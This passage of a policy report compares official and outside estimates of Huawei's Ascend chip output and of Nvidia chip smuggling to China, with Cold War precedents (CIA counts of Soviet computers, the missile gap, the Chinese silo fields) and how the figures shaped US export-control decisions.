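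The one real disagreement left is over how many Ascend dies SMIC made. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, more than Huawei could finish with the memory it had. McGuire reads this as 1.5 million dies, nearly four times the 400,000 in the calculation above. If Patel and colleagues counted each 910C as a pair of dies, the total is 2.5 million and the disagreement is larger.

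Some physical evidence supports a low number. In October 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that key parts of the 910C came from TSMC and the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on China (2025). McGuire suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910B and 910C dies. But researchers can take apart only a few chips, which may not be typical of the hundreds of thousands Huawei sold.

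### What the 2026 evidence shows

The best later evidence on finished chips is data from the market research firm IDC, seen by Reuters. It shows that Huawei shipped about 812,000 chips in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. That is four times Kessler's ceiling and within 1% of SemiAnalysis's estimate. By comparison, Nvidia's figure of one million looks about a quarter too high, and the figure of 300,000 to 400,000 looks too low by more than half.

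Lutnick's statement was about China as a whole, so the better comparison is the 1.65 million cards that all Chinese vendors shipped, though he might not have counted all of them as advanced.

IDC's data are an imperfect test because the press reports don't explain how the firm obtained its numbers, and it seems to have counted weak cards alongside strong ones. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* puts IDC's count of Nvidia cards at about 2.2 million. Yet the H20, Nvidia's main AI chip for China, brought in only $4.6 billion in the spring of 2025, before the US government restricted it. At that year's average price of about $11,400, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, that is roughly 400,000 chips. Sales earlier in the year and smuggled chips might account for some of the rest, but probably not all 1.8 million. If IDC also counted weaker Huawei cards, the number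 of 910Bs and 910Cs was below 812,000.

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. This does little to confirm other analysts' estimates, because Epoch AI builds its Huawei figures from them. The Wall Street Journal's and IDC's figures may also both come from what Huawei said about its own sales. Outside estimates differ even for 2024. Nvidia's report gave a range of 200,000 to 450,000 chips, while SemiAnalysis gave 507,000.

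However, Kessler's figure can be right as a count of finished chips only if IDC's is wrong by a factor of four, and nothing published in 2026 suggests an error that large. The evidence favours about 800,000. Kessler's figure may still be right for chips made entirely in China, since IDC's data don't show who made the dies.

### The official figure rises to "a few million"

In December 2025, six months after Kessler's testimony, the official view seemed to have changed. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* reports that an unnamed person told Bloomberg that US officials had concluded Huawei could produce "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000. Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei* describes the new figure as a revision of earlier forecasts of a few hundred thousand for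 2025.

Even if "a few million" meant only two million, Huawei's capacity would have had to grow at least tenfold in a year while the company used up its TSMC dies. Officials have not published an explanation. They might have learned something new about SMIC in the autumn, or different offices might have counted different things. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked Lutnick for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026. He wrote that it was "far from clear" that China could produce the 910C at scale without illegal help from abroad.

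The new figure now looks far too high. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds, equivalent to 880,000 H100e, and only 430,000 of them are 910Cs. Officials may again have been talking about capacity, since the source said Huawei "would be capable" of producing the chips. But two million 910Cs would equal 1.5 million H100e, and Huawei could not have obtained enough memory for them.

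Officials had also compared whole systems and found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed on a par with Nvidia's NVL72, according to Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025). The Huawei system has 384 910C chips and Nvidia's has 72 B200s. At 0.75 H100e per 910C and 2.5 per B200, the totals are 288 and 180 H100e, so Huawei's system comes out ahead even though each of its chips is less than a third as fast. The comparison is fair for a customer choosing between the two machines, but estimating a country's stock also requires the number of systems, and each CloudMatrix takes 384 chips from a limited supply.

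SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 was also well off, this time too low. Patel and colleagues expected a shortage of HBM to limit Huawei's output to between 250,000 and 300,000 910Cs. They mentioned that Huawei could use slower types of memory, but considered these unsuitable for leading models. Huawei appears to have used them anyway. Epoch AI estimates that half of its 2026 chips have slower memory, which suits the part of a model's work that depends more on arithmetic than on moving data. Smuggled and stockpiled HBM accounted for much of the remaining gap between the forecast and Huawei's output.

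### Statements about smuggling

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. The next month David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, played down the risk, saying that AI servers stand in racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, and that inspectors can easily check whether they are still there. Two days later Kessler took a less relaxed view, telling Congress that America's adversaries were "very good at finding ways around the rules, and that's happening", though he was talking about export controls in general.

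The statements changed as cases became public.

| Date | Speaker | Position | Number of chips given |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Jensen Huang | No evidence of diversion | None |
| June 2025 | David Sacks | Large racks are hard to smuggle and easy to check | None |
| June 2025 | Jeffrey Kessler | Adversaries are getting round the rules | None |
| December 2025 | Nvidia | Rejects the report that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwells | None |
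| March 2026 | Nvidia | Diversion is "a losing proposition", because Nvidia won't service the machines | None |
| October 2026 | Nvidia | Smuggling is "a drop in the bucket" | None |
| 3 December 2026 | Jensen Huang | Smuggling is happening | None |

The March statement appears in Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, an article about the charges in the Supermicro case. Axios wrote that the industry had repeatedly claimed smuggling wasn't happening and that the White House had also downplayed it.

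Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public with his earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of it. Huang replied, "It was not a lie", and said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

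Huang's answer defended a narrower claim than the one he had made in May 2025. By then reporters had interviewed 25 dealers in banned chips and Singapore had opened its fraud investigation, so there was plenty of evidence of diversion, though Nvidia may not have considered any of it proof. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Mollman reports that Huang told the senators this was partly because Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia inspect some of its boxes. Nvidia could still have believed Megaspeed was honest, but that apparent reluctance was some evidence to the contrary.

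Huang also testified that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. That can be true no matter how many chips reached China, because it depends on what Nvidia thought when it made the sale.

### "No evidence" and "no estimate"

A statement that there is no evidence of smuggling is more informative if the speaker has searched thoroughly. Suppose ten large smuggling schemes exist. A company with a 25% chance of noticing each one would miss all ten only about 6% of the time, so finding nothing would be good evidence that there are fewer than ten. With a 5% chance of noticing each, it would miss them all about 60% of the time, so finding nothing would tell us very little. Nvidia has not published how many customers it had checked by May 2025, or how it checked them.

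An official can be sure that smuggling happens and still have no estimate of whether it involves 50,000 chips or a million. Kessler's remark in June 2025 and Huang's testimony in December 2026 both fit that position.

There is no official total for smuggled chips to compare with outside estimates. Prosecutors give quantities for individual cases but don't claim that these cover the whole trade. CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI have published median estimates ranging from 140,000 chips for 2024 alone to 660,000 H100 equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. These estimates all rest on reported cases, so they contradict an official who says there is "no evidence" of smuggling, but not one who says "we don't know how many" chips were smuggled.

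The phrase "a drop in the bucket" comes closest to a claim about scale, and whether it is true depends on what the smuggled chips are compared with. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, about 6% of the 4.5 million it estimates Nvidia sold in all. A company could reasonably regard that share as a minor part of its business. But smuggled hardware makes up roughly a third of China's AI computing power in Epoch AI's median estimate.

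### What each side had to gain

Commerce had a reason to give a low figure for Huawei in June 2025, because Lutnick and Kessler were defending the department's budget and export controls, and a low figure suggested that the controls were working. Kessler did not press that argument as far as he could have. He warned the committee not to take "too much comfort" from the number, and when Representative Ami Bera later called it surprisingly small, he talked about keeping American chips dominant abroad and American technology out of Huawei's hands. The warning may have been sincere, but it also suited his bureau, which was asking for more money.

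By December the administration was justifying its decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, which was easier to defend if Huawei was strong. The official figure was too low in June, when officials wanted to show that controls worked, and too high in December, when they wanted to loosen them. This pattern is suspicious, but there are only two figures, and one comes from an unnamed person. Honest analysts could also have overlooked the TSMC dies in June and then overcorrected.

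Nvidia gains from high estimates of Huawei's output and low estimates of smuggling. If Huawei can supply China anyway, banning Nvidia's chips achieves little, and if nobody smuggles Nvidia's chips, the company doesn't need costly new checks on its customers. Gregory Allen, an expert on semiconductor export controls who supports them, told The Wire China that Nvidia had "really damaged their credibility on Capitol Hill". But Nvidia's figure for Huawei was closer to IDC's count than Kessler's was, so a motive to exaggerate is not enough reason to reject an estimate.

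People who favour strict controls have the opposite incentives. They can cite Huawei's weakness as evidence that the controls work, and widespread smuggling as evidence that the controls need better enforcement. McGuire helped design the controls and argues for keeping them. He described 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate for 2025, although the Wall Street Journal and SemiAnalysis had already published figures of about that size. But he ran his calculation with 800,000 too and found that Huawei would still produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia, so his main argument holds at the higher figure. CNAS wanted more money for enforcement, which a large smuggling estimate helps to justify, but it published a range that went as low as 17,000 chips.

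SemiAnalysis sells research to chip investors, and a striking disagreement with the government is good publicity. It also wanted tighter controls on memory. Its forecast of a high figure for 2025 and a collapse in 2026 suited that argument because the contrast made memory look decisive. The forecast has held up for 2025 but not for 2026.

Huawei has a reason to overstate its output, because it wants customers to believe it can deliver, and a reason to understate it, because a reputation for success invites new restrictions. Two days before Kessler testified, Reuters reported that Huawei's chief executive had told Chinese state media that the United States was exaggerating the company's achievements in AI chips. Huawei could have settled the argument over its 2025 output by publishing its sales by model and the number of chips that used TSMC dies, but publishing the second figure would have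 meant admitting that it had evaded US export controls.

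## How did past classified estimates compare with outside ones?

Nobody outside government can check a current classified estimate of China's chips, if one exists. Old estimates are easier to check, because the US government has released many from the Cold War. Four Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) papers on Soviet computers, written between 1969 and 1985, became public 24 to 42 years later. On that schedule, outsiders would read a 2026 estimate of China's computing between 2050 and 2068. The released Cold War papers have gaps where censors removed sources, and other estimates may still be secret.

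### Counting Soviet computers

The closest precedent for counting China's chips is the American effort to count the Soviet Union's computers. Those computers were also in ordinary buildings, the Soviet Union was also under Western export controls, and its military also kept its own machines secret.

In September 1969, the CIA's *Foreign Computer Capabilities* estimated the Soviet stock at 5,000 to 6,000 computers. It also gave totals for France and Japan, but not for China, because the CIA considered its information too fragmentary for a reliable number.

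The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), a secret memorandum, explains how analysts estimated Soviet output. For each of more than 30 models, they took the reported factory output or the number of known installations in each year, whichever was larger. They filled the many gaps using plant capacities and the dates production started and stopped. They estimated that the USSR built about 5,200 computers from 1955 to 1969 and another 800 in 1970. American companies built about 90,000 and 16,000 in the same periods.

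The analysts also had a list of 1,220 installed Soviet computers, about 20% of the number they thought the country had built. The CIA could estimate the total before calculating that share because it had identified eight significant computer factories. Epoch AI instead starts with an assumed detection rate for smuggled chips and calculates the total from it.

Analysts had found 20% of Soviet computers overall, but that rate may not have held for military ones. Military organisations had 22 of the 1,220 known computers, and the CIA wrote that this probably understated their share. If analysts had found 20% of military computers, the total would be 110, but if they had found only 2%, it would be 1,100. In 1969 the CIA had admitted to having "no positive information" on the digital computers in any Soviet military system.

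A count of computers also hid large differences in power, much as a count of chips does. The CIA estimated that Soviet factories had built 32 BESM-6s, the country's fastest mass-produced model, by the end of 1970. These made up about 0.5% of all Soviet computers but roughly a tenth of their total value at the prices in the memorandum.

### What an outsider could find

The best-known outside work came from Seymour Goodman, an American academic. His *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979) drew on Soviet newspapers, technical journals and published interviews with factory managers, and gave figures for particular models but no national total. Some years after the CIA's memorandum, Time's *Soviet Union* printed a national total of an estimated 22,000 computers, compared with 300,000 in the United States.

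| Model | CIA | Goodman |
|---|---|---|
| BESM-6 | 32 by the end of 1970 | Over 150 by 1977 |
| Ural-11, 14 and 16 | 530 by the end of 1970 | Probably no more than 1,000 ever |
| M-20 and M-220 | 200 by the end of 1970 | Perhaps 3,000 over about 15 years |
| Ryad | 1,700 from 1971 to 1975, including Eastern Europe | Several thousand in use by 1979, including Eastern Europe |

Most of these figures are compatible because they cover different periods. About 355 BESM-6 computers had been built when production ended in 1987, which is consistent with both counts.

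The M-20 and M-220 are the exception. The CIA thought factories were making 20 M-220s a year, so another four years of production would have added only 80. Even with those included, Goodman's figure is about ten times higher. He wrote that the Soviet military used the M-20, and military machines were the ones the CIA was most likely to miss. But he qualified his figure with "perhaps" and cited no source for it, so it isn't good evidence that the CIA was wrong.

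Ryad was a family of computers that the Soviet Union and its allies modelled on IBM's System/360. According to the appendix on sources in the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), there was "little hard information" about them. Analysts had used published material, reports from émigrés and the observations of Western visitors, along with sources that the censor has blacked out. In 1974, for example, several Americans toured the Minsk computer plant. They judged that it could make 400 to 500 computers a year and saw that it was making twice as many of one Ryad model as of an older machine. From this, the CIA estimated that the plant made 300 Ryads and 150 of the older model a year, a calculation that an academic on the same tour could have done.

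The CIA and Goodman also seem to have relied on the same Soviet official, a senior planner named Rakovskiy, for the size of the Ryad plan. The CIA cites his 1971 hint that 12,000 to 15,000 Ryads would be available by 1975, and concludes that factories delivered 10–15% of what the planners expected. Goodman cites an American commentary on an article by Rakovskiy, and suggests that factories delivered about a third.

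The CIA's later work suggests that its 1971 total missed something. In the memorandum, analysts valued Soviet computer production in 1970 at about 150 million rubles. The 1977 paper uses official Soviet statistics, which give 905 million rubles for 1971. Production can't have grown sixfold in a year. The Soviet category may have included spare parts and other equipment that the CIA had left out, or military computers that it had never found, but the released papers don't show which.

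### The IBMs nobody counted

The Soviet Union also smuggled computers. According to the CIA, it began copying IBM's designs after secretly acquiring "an unknown number" of System/360 machines in the mid-to-late 1960s. Goodman knew that Soviet buyers could obtain whole IBM systems illegally, but he considered covert purchases outside his article's scope. So neither the CIA nor Goodman published a figure for smuggled computers, the part of the Soviet stock most similar to smuggled Nvidia chips.

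The CIA believed that imports of all kinds were a small part of the Soviet computing stock, so a large error in the smuggled share would hardly have changed the total. Such an error would matter more for China today, because smuggled chips probably make up a much larger share of its stock.

By 1985 the CIA was putting less weight on counting computers. Its *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) measures the American lead in years, based on when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products. The lead ranged from at least three years for internal memory to more than ten for the best magnetic storage. A lead in years is easier to establish than the size of a stock, because one delivered machine is enough to date a technology.

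When classified estimates did give a quantity, the range was wide. Companies outside the Communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected, from "fragmentary information", that Soviet production was two to three orders of magnitude lower, or about 60,000 to 600,000. The top of that range is ten times the bottom, an even wider spread than Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips.

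Neither the CIA nor outside analysts were clearly closer to the true number of Soviet computers. The CIA's count was fuller, with a total and a breakdown by model, but secrecy gave it only a modest advantage because much of its evidence came from factory visits and the press. Goodman's group kept publishing, including in *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union* (Goodman, McHenry and Wolcott, 1989). Outsiders later got help from many scientists and engineers who had worked on Soviet computing, a source neither side had in 1971. Peter Wolcott wrote in his 1993 dissertation, *Soviet Advanced Technology*, that he could not have completed it without them.

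Some of this applies to Chinese-made chips. A few known factories make them, so governments and outsiders can both estimate output from capacity and yield, and both can be wrong in the same way, as the dispute over Huawei's 2025 output showed. Neither can estimate smuggled chips this way, because those chips don't come from Chinese factories. Officials today have one advantage the CIA lacked in 1971, because American licence files cover much of China's lawful supply but covered very little of the Soviet stock, which was mostly home-made.

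### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States. This supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

*Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the US intelligence agencies' joint estimate numbered for 1959, projected 35 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. The next *National Intelligence Estimate* set out three possible Soviet programmes. By mid-1961, the largest would let Soviet planners count on severely damaging most American bomber bases in a first salvo. Even the smallest would threaten the main American cities with massive destruction sometime in 1961.

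The agencies disagreed about how large the force would be. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a top-secret memorandum, lists their 1960 projections. The last row of the table gives the agencies' later estimate, made with better evidence.

| | ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | ICBM launchers, 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force projection | 200 | 700 |
| CIA projection | 150 | 400 |
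| Army and Navy projection | 50 | 200 |
| Later estimate | 10–25 | 105–120 |

*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, published by the State Department, gave the figure of 10 to 25 in September 1961. The CIA's projection for that year was therefore 6 to 15 times too high. Even the revised figure was probably too high, since historians now generally count four deployed launchers, plus pads at the test range. The 1963 figures come from an October estimate, also published by the State Department. By then the agencies had identified 18 missile complexes, and the lowest of the 1960 projections still exceeded the number of working launchers by at least two-thirds.

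Outside estimates were less accurate than classified ones. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop predicted in 1958 that the Soviet Union would have 1,000 ICBMs by 1961. Nobody outside government could check such a number, so published estimates depended heavily on leaks and on what politicians chose to repeat.

### What the satellites changed

Analysts in 1960 knew a lot about Soviet missile tests but little about where the missiles were deployed. They therefore estimated how many missiles Soviet industry could build and assumed it was building close to that number. A working group of military and intelligence analysts searched for launch sites and reported in April 1960 that the only operational one was the test range at Tyuratam. This should have counted against the large projections, but American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so there could have been other sites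 elsewhere.

An estimate from June 1961, which the CIA (1961) has since released, still relied on indirect evidence, including test firings, signs of production, regions suitable for launch sites and the cover addresses of suspected missile units. The State Department, the Army and the Navy added their own positions.

Satellites began returning film in August 1960. By September 1961 the agencies had what the State Department's text calls "a much firmer base" for their estimates. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study by Bird and Bird for the CIA, credits this kind of technology with resolving the missile gap.

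The pictures worked so well because early ICBM sites were large and fixed, and needed railways to supply them. Analysts could list the ground where such sites might be and then work out how much of it they had photographed:

total launchers ≈ launchers found ÷ share of suitable ground photographed

If the satellites had covered 80% of that ground and shown 12 launchers, the best estimate of the total would be 15. Analysts could measure that 80% detection rate from their own maps, but anyone estimating the number of smuggled chips has to assume a detection rate.

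The new information lowered some figures but strongly supported the existing estimate for medium-range missiles. The agencies had gone wrong mainly where they had to project a new programme without seeing it.

From September 1961, classified estimates of Soviet ICBMs were much more accurate than outside ones because they drew on satellite images. Satellites would not give the same advantage with chips, which are kept indoors. Before the satellites, classified projections were wrong because they treated the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build as the number it had. The same mistake is easy to make with chips, and the official forecast for Huawei's 2026 output may be an example.

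Institutional interests may also have affected the estimates. The Air Force, which wanted money for its own bombers and missiles, gave the highest number. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for that money, gave the lowest number, which was the closest to the truth. They may have had better judgement, or the low number that suited their interests may just have happened to be more accurate.

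### The silos in the desert

By 2021, outsiders could buy satellite images good enough to find missile sites. That April, Admiral Charles Richard, who oversaw American nuclear forces as head of US Strategic Command, warned Congress of a rapid Chinese build-up that included silo-based ICBMs. His warning prompted two groups of researchers to search commercial images of the Chinese countryside.

*Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) reported that Eveleth had identified 120 silos under construction near Yumen, in Gansu province, in images from the company Planet. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a private research group in Washington, then found a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang. According to *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China*, he found it by looking for the inflatable domes that Chinese engineers put over silos to hide the digging. FAS already knew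 what to look for because it had found 14 new silos at a military training site that February.

The disclosures followed quickly, as the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* records.

| Public disclosure, 2021 | Site | Silos | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Yumen | About 120 | Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California |
| 26 July | Hami | About 110 | FAS |
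| 12 August | Hanggin Banner, Inner Mongolia | Similar to the other two | A research institute of the US Air Force |

After the second find, Strategic Command said the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along. Its commander, Richard, then encouraged people to keep looking, according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking For More Chinese Missile*. On the day of the third disclosure, The Washington Times (2021) reported that US intelligence agencies had identified that field in satellite images in the past several weeks.

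Officials probably knew first. Richard's April warning came more than two months before the Yumen report, and outside analysts concluded that he must have known about the sites. But construction at Hami had begun only in March, so in April he may have known much less about that field than about Yumen. No intelligence report showing when the agencies found each field has become public. Officials said they knew about the third field only weeks before the public did, a far shorter lead than in the Megaspeed case.

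There was no visible disagreement about the number of silos. The outsiders' work was more useful to other researchers because they published pictures and locations that anyone could check, while Richard's warning had included neither.

A silo does not necessarily hold a missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* notes that China had neither confirmed nor denied what the sites were for, and that much about them remained uncertain. In late 2025 the Pentagon judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the three fields, which have over 300 silos in total. Counting one missile per silo might have overstated the number by a factor of three.

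Outsiders matched the government on silos because the silos were in open desert, looked alike and took months to build. Tearline's *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields* uses the features of the three known fields to map other regions where China could quickly build more. Outsiders can probably find most large data centres in a similar way, but finding a data centre, like finding a silo, doesn't show what is inside. A smuggler can bring a thousand chips into an existing hall in a few lorries and take them out again before the next satellite image.

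Richard's warning showed that an official can help outside researchers without revealing a source. An official could help them find chips in the same way by naming a company or district. Researchers could then search the relevant procurement papers, company records and power connections. The official who said DeepSeek's Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia gave a hint of this kind.

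## How have the estimates shaped policy?

An estimate can come before a decision without influencing it. In the table, a link between the two is "documented" if the officials who made the decision published the evidence as their reason, "claimed" if journalists or unnamed officials say the evidence mattered, and "coincident" if only the order of events supports it.

| Evidence | Decision | Link |
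|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's report on Huawei's output | Allowing H200 sales to China, December 2025 | Claimed |
| Officials' view that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026 | Allowing H200 sales to China, December 2025 | Claimed |
| Published totals of smuggled chips | Adding export-control bills to the defence bill, December 2026 | Coincident |
| Press reports about Megaspeed and Nvidia | Remote-access rule and Megaspeed's blacklisting, November 2026 | Claimed |
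| Commerce's finding of a raised diversion risk in five countries | Licence requirement for those countries, November 2026 | Documented |

The one documented link starts from a judgement about risk, not from a number of chips.

### Nvidia's report and the H200 decision

In 2025 Nvidia gave the US government a report on Huawei, which The Wire China has reviewed. Nvidia expected Huawei to sell 1 million AI chips that year. It also expected SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, to have made more than 700,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of 2026, with output reaching 50,000 a month. It expected SMIC to be making several million of the weaker 910B by 2027.

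Nvidia took the figures in the report from SemiAnalysis, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Wall Street firms such as Bernstein and Morgan Stanley. It did no new modelling. An official who compared Nvidia's numbers with SemiAnalysis's would therefore have been checking some of them against their own source.

Nvidia argued that Huawei had "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand", and that Huawei's sales would soar if Washington kept Nvidia out of China. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s there.

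The Wire China concludes that the pitch and Jensen Huang's personal diplomacy worked. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reports that Huang met Trump privately a few days before the announcement. Even if Nvidia did persuade the president, nobody outside the White House can say how much the figures and the meeting each contributed.

Bloomberg's account of the deliberations comes from one unnamed person. Over several weeks, officials considered everything from selling China no AI chips to flooding the market and overwhelming Huawei. They chose to allow sales of the H200 because it would leave American customers about 18 months ahead in the chips they could buy. They thought the risk was acceptable because Huawei already offered comparable systems. The belief that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026 added urgency, so if the source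 is right, an estimate helped to change policy.

That estimate doesn't match Nvidia's report. At 50,000 a month, SMIC would make 600,000 of the 910C chips in a year. The "several million" chips in the report were 910Bs, and the date given was 2027. Nvidia also cited a stockpile of 2 to 3 million chips that TSMC had already made for Huawei. Officials may have misread one of these numbers or taken theirs from another source.

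The White House gave no figure in its public explanation. Its spokesman, Kush Desai, said the administration wanted to ensure "the dominance of the American tech stack", Tom's Hardware reported.

The decision also relied on Chinese companies buying the H200. Four days after the announcement, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said, "They're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Even with a perfect count of Huawei's chips, officials would not have known what Beijing would allow its companies to buy.

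### What the critics said

Gregory Allen, an export-control expert, told The Wire China that Nvidia was trying to "scare U.S. policymakers". He argued that having many chips doesn't make a company competitive, and that Huawei's chips aren't directly comparable with Nvidia's.

Chris McGuire estimated that 800,000 chips would have about 5% of the processing power of Nvidia's 2025 output. By the same method, the million chips in Nvidia's report would have less than 7%, even if all of them were 910Cs, which would not have been enough for Huawei to supply the world.

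Lennart Heim, an independent researcher on chips and AI policy, asked why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make millions of chips at home. He also compared the TSMC stockpile with American output, which he puts at the equivalent of more than 60 million 910Cs over 2025 and 2026. Three million chips would be 5% of that. If the chips were single dies, as other accounts describe them, Huawei could assemble at most 1.5 million 910Cs, or 2.5%.

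These objections are mainly to Nvidia's conclusion. Nvidia's count for 2025 was only about a quarter above the shipments that IDC later recorded. The critics are right that a chip count is a poor measure of computing power, and that Huawei could not satisfy global demand. But Huawei could still be important in China, where Chinese vendors sold 41% of AI cards in 2025, according to IDC.

Nvidia declined to comment on the report, but its spokesperson told The Wire China that the ability of Chinese companies to build and scale competitive AI systems "is a fact", and pointed to leading Chinese models optimised for domestic hardware. That doesn't answer the objection about quantity, because a model can run well on Huawei's chips even if Huawei can make only a few of them. DeepSeek also probably trained its V4 model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

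Opponents of the sales also cited estimates. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited publicly available estimates that US firms would make at least twenty times as many chips as Chinese firms in 2025, adjusted for performance, and at least fifty times as many in 2026. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself in a single year until at least 2028. His analysis appeared after Trump's announcement, so it could have influenced only the January rule, in which BIS capped the sales but still allowed them.

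### One low figure, several arguments

Kessler's Commerce Department estimate of at most 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025 was probably much too low as a count of finished chips, but people on several sides found it useful. McGuire cited it, along with higher estimates, in an analysis that described Huawei as "evidence that the controls are working". Kessler had warned Congress not to take too much comfort from the figure.

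The June estimate of 200,000 chips helped the case for selling in December. Bloomberg compared it with the new estimate of "a few million", which made it look as if Huawei would grow at least tenfold in a year. If the June figure had been 800,000, 2 million would have been a two-and-a-half-fold increase. An official estimate that was too low may therefore have made Huawei look more threatening six months later.

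A low estimate of Huawei's chip output is compatible with several policies, because the choice among them depends on forecasts that a single year's count can't settle. People who think Huawei will stay weak as long as it lacks good chipmaking equipment will want to keep the export controls. Those who expect it to catch up will want either to tighten the controls while there is time or to sell Nvidia's chips now and take Huawei's customers.

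### What Congress has cited

Lawmakers have mostly argued from individual smuggling cases. After prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges in March 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Axios, "No American AI chips to China". He also pointed to the smuggled Blackwell chips that had made news the month before.

Leland Miller, of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, said that nobody would run such a scheme unless Chinese companies were desperate for advanced chips. This is a good reply to the reasoning behind the H200 decision, because Chinese buyers would have less reason to pay smugglers if Huawei's systems were as good and as plentiful as officials reportedly believed. But a few large cases are enough to support the argument, so it holds equally well whether the total is 300,000 chips or 1.6 million.

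In a letter of 12 November 2026, senators urged the Commerce Department to deal with smuggling, remote access and the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that they cited estimates that China's best AI trails America's by six to nine months. Like the CIA's measure of Soviet computing in 1985, a lag can be estimated without counting machines. But it is a poor guide to whether chip controls work, because it also depends on researchers, data and algorithms.

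The main bills don't depend on a total either. The Chip Security Act would require location checks regardless of how many chips smugglers have moved. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. In the debate over BIS's budget, Kessler stressed caseloads, and Lutnick fines.

Outside analysts' totals may still have had some influence. A congressional staff member who has read that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips is less likely to treat the Supermicro case as an exception. But conversations between researchers and staff leave little public record, so the evidence shows only that the totals and the policy coincided.

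On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published official numbers from confidential licence records. BIS had approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The committee noted that both companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences.

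EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". At one H100e per chip, these approvals would equal nearly half of what outside analysts think China holds. Two weeks after the records' release, the export-control package gained the support of the last senator it needed. The records may have helped win that support, but the scandal at Nvidia was in the news at the same time.

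### Secret warnings and public pressure

According to officials quoted in The Straits Times, President Trump played down concerns about Alice Huang's links to Chinese intelligence when officials privately briefed him, because he saw Jensen Huang as a valuable ally and Nvidia as essential to the economy and the stock market. Nobody in the administration warned Jensen Huang, who was seeing her, that US intelligence had linked her to China's spy agency.

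A small group of senior officials also received a classified memo, overseen by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, before Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited in *Trump briefed on Jensen Huang spy claim as Nvidia's $25M gift scrutinized* (Mesa, 2026). Jensen Huang was not on the original list of executives for the trip, but Trump picked him up in Alaska. The memo may have been why Huang was left off the list, though the newspaper could not establish that.

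Trump disputes part of this. In November he said he had heard about the matter "not too long ago" and had not known of it before the May trip. Asked about an intelligence memo, he said it might have come up but "didn't make much of an impact on me".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had for months favoured blacklisting Megaspeed, according to Reuters' *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed* (2026). Bessent had an interest in blaming Commerce, but if he is right, the lack of action wasn't due to a lack of information. Trump later said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been careful not to upset China, which suggests that diplomatic concerns outweighed the evidence.

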